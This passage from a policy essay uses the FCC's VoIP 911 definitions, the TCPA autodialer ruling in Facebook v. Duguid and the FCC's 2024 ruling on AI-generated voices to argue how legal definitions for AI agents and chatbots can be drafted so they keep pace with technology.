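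The fourth feature excluded any service that could only make calls or only receive them. Skype sold outgoing calls to ordinary telephones and separately sold telephone numbers on which users could receive calls. A customer who bought both could make and receive calls like any telephone user, but neither product had the fourth feature by itself. Skype had started selling outgoing calls in 2004, before the order, so it did not invent the split to escape the rule. An AI firm could split a product in the same way today by selling a letting agency one agent that reads its mail and another that sends it.

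The FCC knew about the gap from the start. In the 2005 order, it asked for comments on covering other VoIP services and said it was ready to expand the rules if necessary.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2005 | The FCC releases the order on two-way services and asks about others |
| November 2005 | Two-way services must comply |
| July 2011 | The FCC proposes to cover services that only make outgoing calls |
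| March 2018 | Congress tells the FCC to consider location rules for 911 calls on any technology |
| August 2019 | The FCC extends the duties to outgoing-only services |
| January 2022 | Outgoing-only services must comply |

The extension came 14 years after the first order, and users of outgoing-only services waited 16 years longer than other VoIP customers for the protection to take effect. Microsoft closed Skype in May 2025, so the duty covered the service for little more than three years.

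### Whether the gap did any harm

The FCC's *Implementing Kari’s Law and Section 506 of RAY BAUM’S Act* (2019) describes the split between outgoing and incoming services as a "regulatory sleight of hand" that let providers avoid basic public duties. Microsoft disagreed. It had voluntarily enabled emergency calls from Skype in Australia, Denmark, Finland and the United Kingdom, which have a combined population of roughly 100 million, and reported only 1,788 such calls in 23 months, or about 78 a month. It said that calls shorter than a minute, which it thought were mostly accidental or malicious, outnumbered longer ones by almost two to one. It also said that if a call from an outgoing-only service dropped, the emergency operator could not call back.

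The FCC drew the opposite conclusion from the same calls, taking them as evidence that some people had needed help and turned to Skype to get it. It also noted that Microsoft's figures were inconsistent, because the company counted 2,000 calls of less than a minute in a total of 1,788. The FCC agreed with BRETSA, a Colorado emergency authority, that reaching 911 at all matters more than being able to restore a dropped call by calling back.

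Both sides had a point. Even a few real emergencies justify a duty that costs little to meet, but Microsoft's numbers suggest that the 14-year gap probably did limited damage, because most people used a mobile phone instead. A similar gap in a rule on a widely used AI feature, such as access to email, could do much more harm.

The FCC also stopped basing its definition on customers' expectations, as it had in 2005. It explained that such a test does not protect people who do not know that their device cannot reach 911. Congress had recently named a law after Kari Hunt, whose husband killed her in a Texas motel room in 2013. Her nine-year-old daughter dialled 911 four times, but the calls failed because the motel's telephones required callers to dial 9 first. The child expected the calls to work, and a rule based on what informed customers expect of motel telephones would not have helped her.

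### Choosing a replacement

The FCC first proposed a new category, "911 VoIP Service", for services that generally let users start a 911 call. Under that definition, a provider could have avoided 911 duties simply by blocking 911 calls. A law that required accurate activity logs only from AI agents that keep logs would have the same flaw.

The FCC instead kept its definition and added services that generally let users call the ordinary telephone network. A provider can still avoid the rule by dropping calls to ordinary telephones, but those calls are what its customers pay for, so the lost value V in the earlier formula for redesigning a product is nearly the whole business. Calls between two users of the same app, such as WhatsApp, remain outside the rule because they don't use the telephone network.

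Changing the definition was awkward because other laws relied on it. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) applied wiretapping duties to the same category of services, and Congress later referred to the definition in laws on emergency calls, disability access and false caller identification. The FCC therefore changed it only for 911 purposes. An outgoing-only service now counts as interconnected under the emergency rules but as non-interconnected under the disability access rules. Chatbot laws that copy one state's definition could create the same problem, since amending the original would not amend the copies.

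### The dialling machine of 1991

In 1991 Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) to restrict automated calls. One part restricts calls to mobile phones and certain other lines from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the person called has consented or there is an emergency. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) sets out, the statute defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to do two things:

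- "store or produce telephone numbers to be called", followed by a comma and the condition "using a random or sequential number generator"
- dial those numbers

The autodialer definition suited the machines of the time. A sequential number generator starts at a number such as 555-0100 and counts upwards. If a hospital has the hundred numbers from 0100 to 0199, the generator can make a machine ring all of them within minutes and block the hospital's lines. A random number generator can lead a machine to ring an ambulance service by chance.

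Companies later stopped needing number generators because software could dial from their own customer databases or from purchased lists of likely buyers. An insurer sells far more policies by calling people who recently asked about insurance than by calling random numbers. V was therefore negative in the redesign formula: the change that took callers outside the definition also improved their business, so they would have made it even without the TCPA.

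Regulators and judges tried to stretch the definition of an autodialer to cover more devices. In 2003 the FCC decided that it covered predictive dialers, which ring numbers before staff are free and connect whoever answers. In 2018 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that it covered any device that automatically dials stored numbers. The same year, another appeals court rejected a broad FCC reading, warning that if every smartphone were an autodialer the law would have an "eye-popping sweep".

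### Facebook v. Duguid

Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account linked to his number, although he had never opened an account. He could not stop the texts, so he sued on behalf of himself and others. Facebook replied that its system texted numbers in a database and did not generate random or sequential numbers. All nine Supreme Court justices sided with Facebook, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the main opinion.

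Duguid read "using a random or sequential number generator" as applying only to the word "produce", so that a machine that merely stored numbers would qualify. The Court applied the phrase to both "store" and "produce", because the two verbs share an object and a comma separates them from the phrase. It also reasoned that the harms Congress had described, blocked emergency lines and businesses with all their lines tied up, come from generated numbers. Finally, Duguid's reading would have covered virtually every modern mobile phone, since phones store numbers and can dial them.

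Duguid warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", one that would soon be out of date. The Court answered that this might be true but that it could not rewrite the statute to update it. VOA quoted Duguid's lawyer, Sergei Lemberg, as saying that anyone could now avoid liability by using technology like Facebook's. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen complained in *Supreme Court Takes a Chainsaw to the TCPA* that the Court had reduced the law to a response to "a problem that no longer exists".

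The decision also matters for AI rules that depend on human approval. *Turning the TCPA Tide* (Brennan, Sura et al., 2021) reports that companies whose staff pressed a button to send each text had argued that this human step kept their systems outside the definition of an autodialer. The Court declined to use human involvement as a test because the line was too hard to draw, and Justice Neil Gorsuch noted at the hearing that the statute does not mention it. A legislature that wants human approval to determine whether a rule applies therefore has to say so in the text.

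### Lawsuits after the ruling

Brennan and colleagues, lawyers writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, compared the number of federal TCPA suits in the six months before and after the ruling. Suits fell 31%, from 975 to 674, and in California, where the appeals court had used the broad definition, they fell 42%. The researchers found no rise in automated calls over the same short period. The Chamber had supported Facebook in the case and has long campaigned against such suits, but the lawsuit counts come from court records.

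Filings then rose again. National Law Review's *TCPA CLASS ACTION FILINGS EXPLODE* (2025) reports 2,788 suits in 2024, up 67% from 2023, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports a further 0.8% rise in 2025. CompliancePoint's *TCPA Litigation Trends 2025* (2026) has different totals (1,506 in 2023, 1,641 in 2024 and 2,628 in 2025), which place the jump a year later. Both series show far more suits in 2025 than in 2023. Consumers filed 255 class actions in April 2026, a monthly record according to TCPAWorld's *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART* (2026).

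These totals cover the whole statute, including its rules on recorded voices and its do-not-call list, so they do not show that the autodialer definition still works. More likely, lawyers moved to the parts of the law that the Court had left alone.

Florida, by contrast, had a new law within three months of the ruling that covered sales calls and texts from any "automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers". Brennan and colleagues compared the 114 days before and after the law took effect and found that telephone suits in Florida's state courts rose from 20 to 78, while federal suits there fell from 73 to 35.

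### An "artificial" voice

The TCPA has a second restriction, which applies whatever equipment dials the call. Fox Rothschild's *At what point do we simply say* (2020) explains that the Act bars using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent in calls to homes and certain other lines, including mobile phones. Congress was thinking of taped messages and the crude speech synthesisers of the time.

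In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. The FCC had begun asking about AI and automated calls the previous November. On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, it announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 Act. The ruling took effect immediately and needed no new legislation.

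The FCC could act quickly because the word "artificial" describes the sound the listener hears, whether a tape, a chip or a neural network produced it. The statute still leaves some cases uncertain, such as whether a voice is artificial when call-centre software changes a worker's accent during a live conversation.

It also doesn't cover text messages, because they have no voice. Suppose the letting agency has an AI agent tell people about vacant flats.

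| How the agent contacts people | Federal autodialer restriction | Artificial voice restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Texts numbers that it generates in sequence | Applies | Does not apply |
| Texts people on the agency's stored list | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Calls people on the stored list in an AI voice | Does not apply | Applies |
| Shows staff each number, and they call and speak | Does not apply | Does not apply |

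The method in the second row is the cheapest way to reach thousands of people, and the agent could write a different persuasive message to each person. Yet only other rules, such as the do-not-call list and state law, limit it.

Even the meaning of "call" has become less certain. The FCC and the lower courts treated texts as calls for years, and in *Duguid* the Supreme Court assumed this without deciding it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing TCPA suits need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Some judges have since ruled that texts are not calls under the do-not-call provisions, and others have disagreed. Courts could also reject the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices, though a judge would struggle to justify finding that a cloned voice is not "artificial" under the Act.

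### Mechanism, connection or effect

The four triggers depend on different kinds of fact. The autodialer definition depends on a mechanism, the number generator inside the machine. Part 68 and the VoIP definition depend mainly on a connection to the telephone network. The voice restriction depends on an effect, the sound a person hears.

| Trigger | What technology did next | How the law kept up |
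|---|---|---|
| Connection at the plug (1975) | New kinds of device | The trigger already covered them |
| Connection in both directions (2005) | Popular one-way services | The FCC amended the definition after 14 years |
| Number generator (1991) | Dialling from stored lists | The FCC and some courts stretched it until 2021, when the Supreme Court stopped them |
| Artificial voice (1991) | AI voice cloning | The FCC applied the existing words |

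A mechanism is the worst of the three because engineers replace mechanisms for their own reasons, and AI developers do so every few months. A law on chatbots that "store summaries of past conversations in a database" would not cover a product that rereads the full transcripts, though the user would notice no difference. A payment rule that covers agents "using a card token" or an email rule that covers "connectors" would have the same problem.

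Definitions based on connections last longer if they name a connection that customers want and do not require several at once. The telephone network has moved from copper wire to mobile and internet technology since 1968, but people still need to reach ordinary telephones. For AI agents, the comparable connections are the ability to send messages from a person's account, move that person's money or change files on someone else's computer. A duty that applied to agents that can either send or read mail, without requiring both, would avoid repeating the FCC's mistake with Skype, but it would also cover many harmless products.

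Part 68 worked so well partly because its limits were electrical and could be measured at the plug. No such measurement can show whether a message is fraudulent. A law can therefore use a connection to define which AI products it covers, but the connection does not provide a simple test that those products must pass.

Definitions based on effects last longest when the effects are specific. The phrase "an artificial voice" has lasted for more than 30 years. The payment rule suggested earlier, based on the lack of fresh approval, would be similar, because the account's owner and the bank can both tell whether the owner approved a payment.

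### Whether functional definitions are too vague

The same statute also provides good evidence for opponents of broad definitions. The TCPA lets people sue for $500 per unlawful call or text, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A company that sends 20,000 texts therefore risks between $10 million and $30 million, and it cannot safely wait for a court to decide whether its software counts as an autodialer. Under the broad reading that the Supreme Court rejected, the owner of an ordinary smartphone could have had the same problem. Part of the objection is that lawyers would not have sued most smartphone owners, so the law's effect would have depended on whom they chose to sue. In the six months before the ruling, three law firms brought nearly a third of all federal TCPA suits.

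Florida's experience also supports the objection. "Selection or dialing" described a function that almost any modern sales software performs. In 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and". It also required people who receive unwanted texts to reply "STOP" and give the sender 15 days to comply before suing.

But the narrow technical definition did not produce predictable enforcement either. *Unplanned Obsolescence*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review* from before the ruling, describes how the FCC struggled to apply the autodialer definition to new devices and how federal courts disagreed about its meaning. For years the same dialling software could be lawful in one part of the country and unlawful in another. The article argues that legislators should regulate the idea of a device rather than a particular device, because new devices appear constantly. Once a mechanism goes out of use,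 regulators must either stretch the definition, which makes it as unpredictable as a vague one, or leave the harm unaddressed.

Florida made the mistake of regulating a function, automated selection and dialling, that has no necessary link to harm. A shop reminding its customers about a sale and a fraudster with a stolen list both use it. Artificial voices are more closely linked to harm, since a listener may take one for a real person, and consent makes their use lawful. "Meeting a user's social needs", from California's companion chatbot law, falls somewhere between the two, because it describes an effect on a person that is hard to observe.

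Several drafting choices would make an effect-based rule on AI agents more predictable. The statute could define the effect and let the regulator publish a list of products presumed to be covered. Companies could ask for a ruling before launch, and the statute could protect those that rely on it in good faith. This protection matters more now that trial courts may disagree with the FCC. Large damages could apply only to listed products, while the regulator could order changes in unclear cases.

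Who may change a definition also matters. Congress wrote the autodialer definition into the statute, so only Congress could replace it, and it has not done so since 1991. The FCC wrote the VoIP definition and could amend it, yet took eight years to act on its own 2011 proposal. When the idea returned in 2018, one FCC commissioner accused the agency in a statement of trying to "dredge up old arguments". A law on AI agents could both let the regulator amend its definition and give it a deadline, for instance by requiring it every two years to close each known gap or publish its reasons for leaving the gap open.
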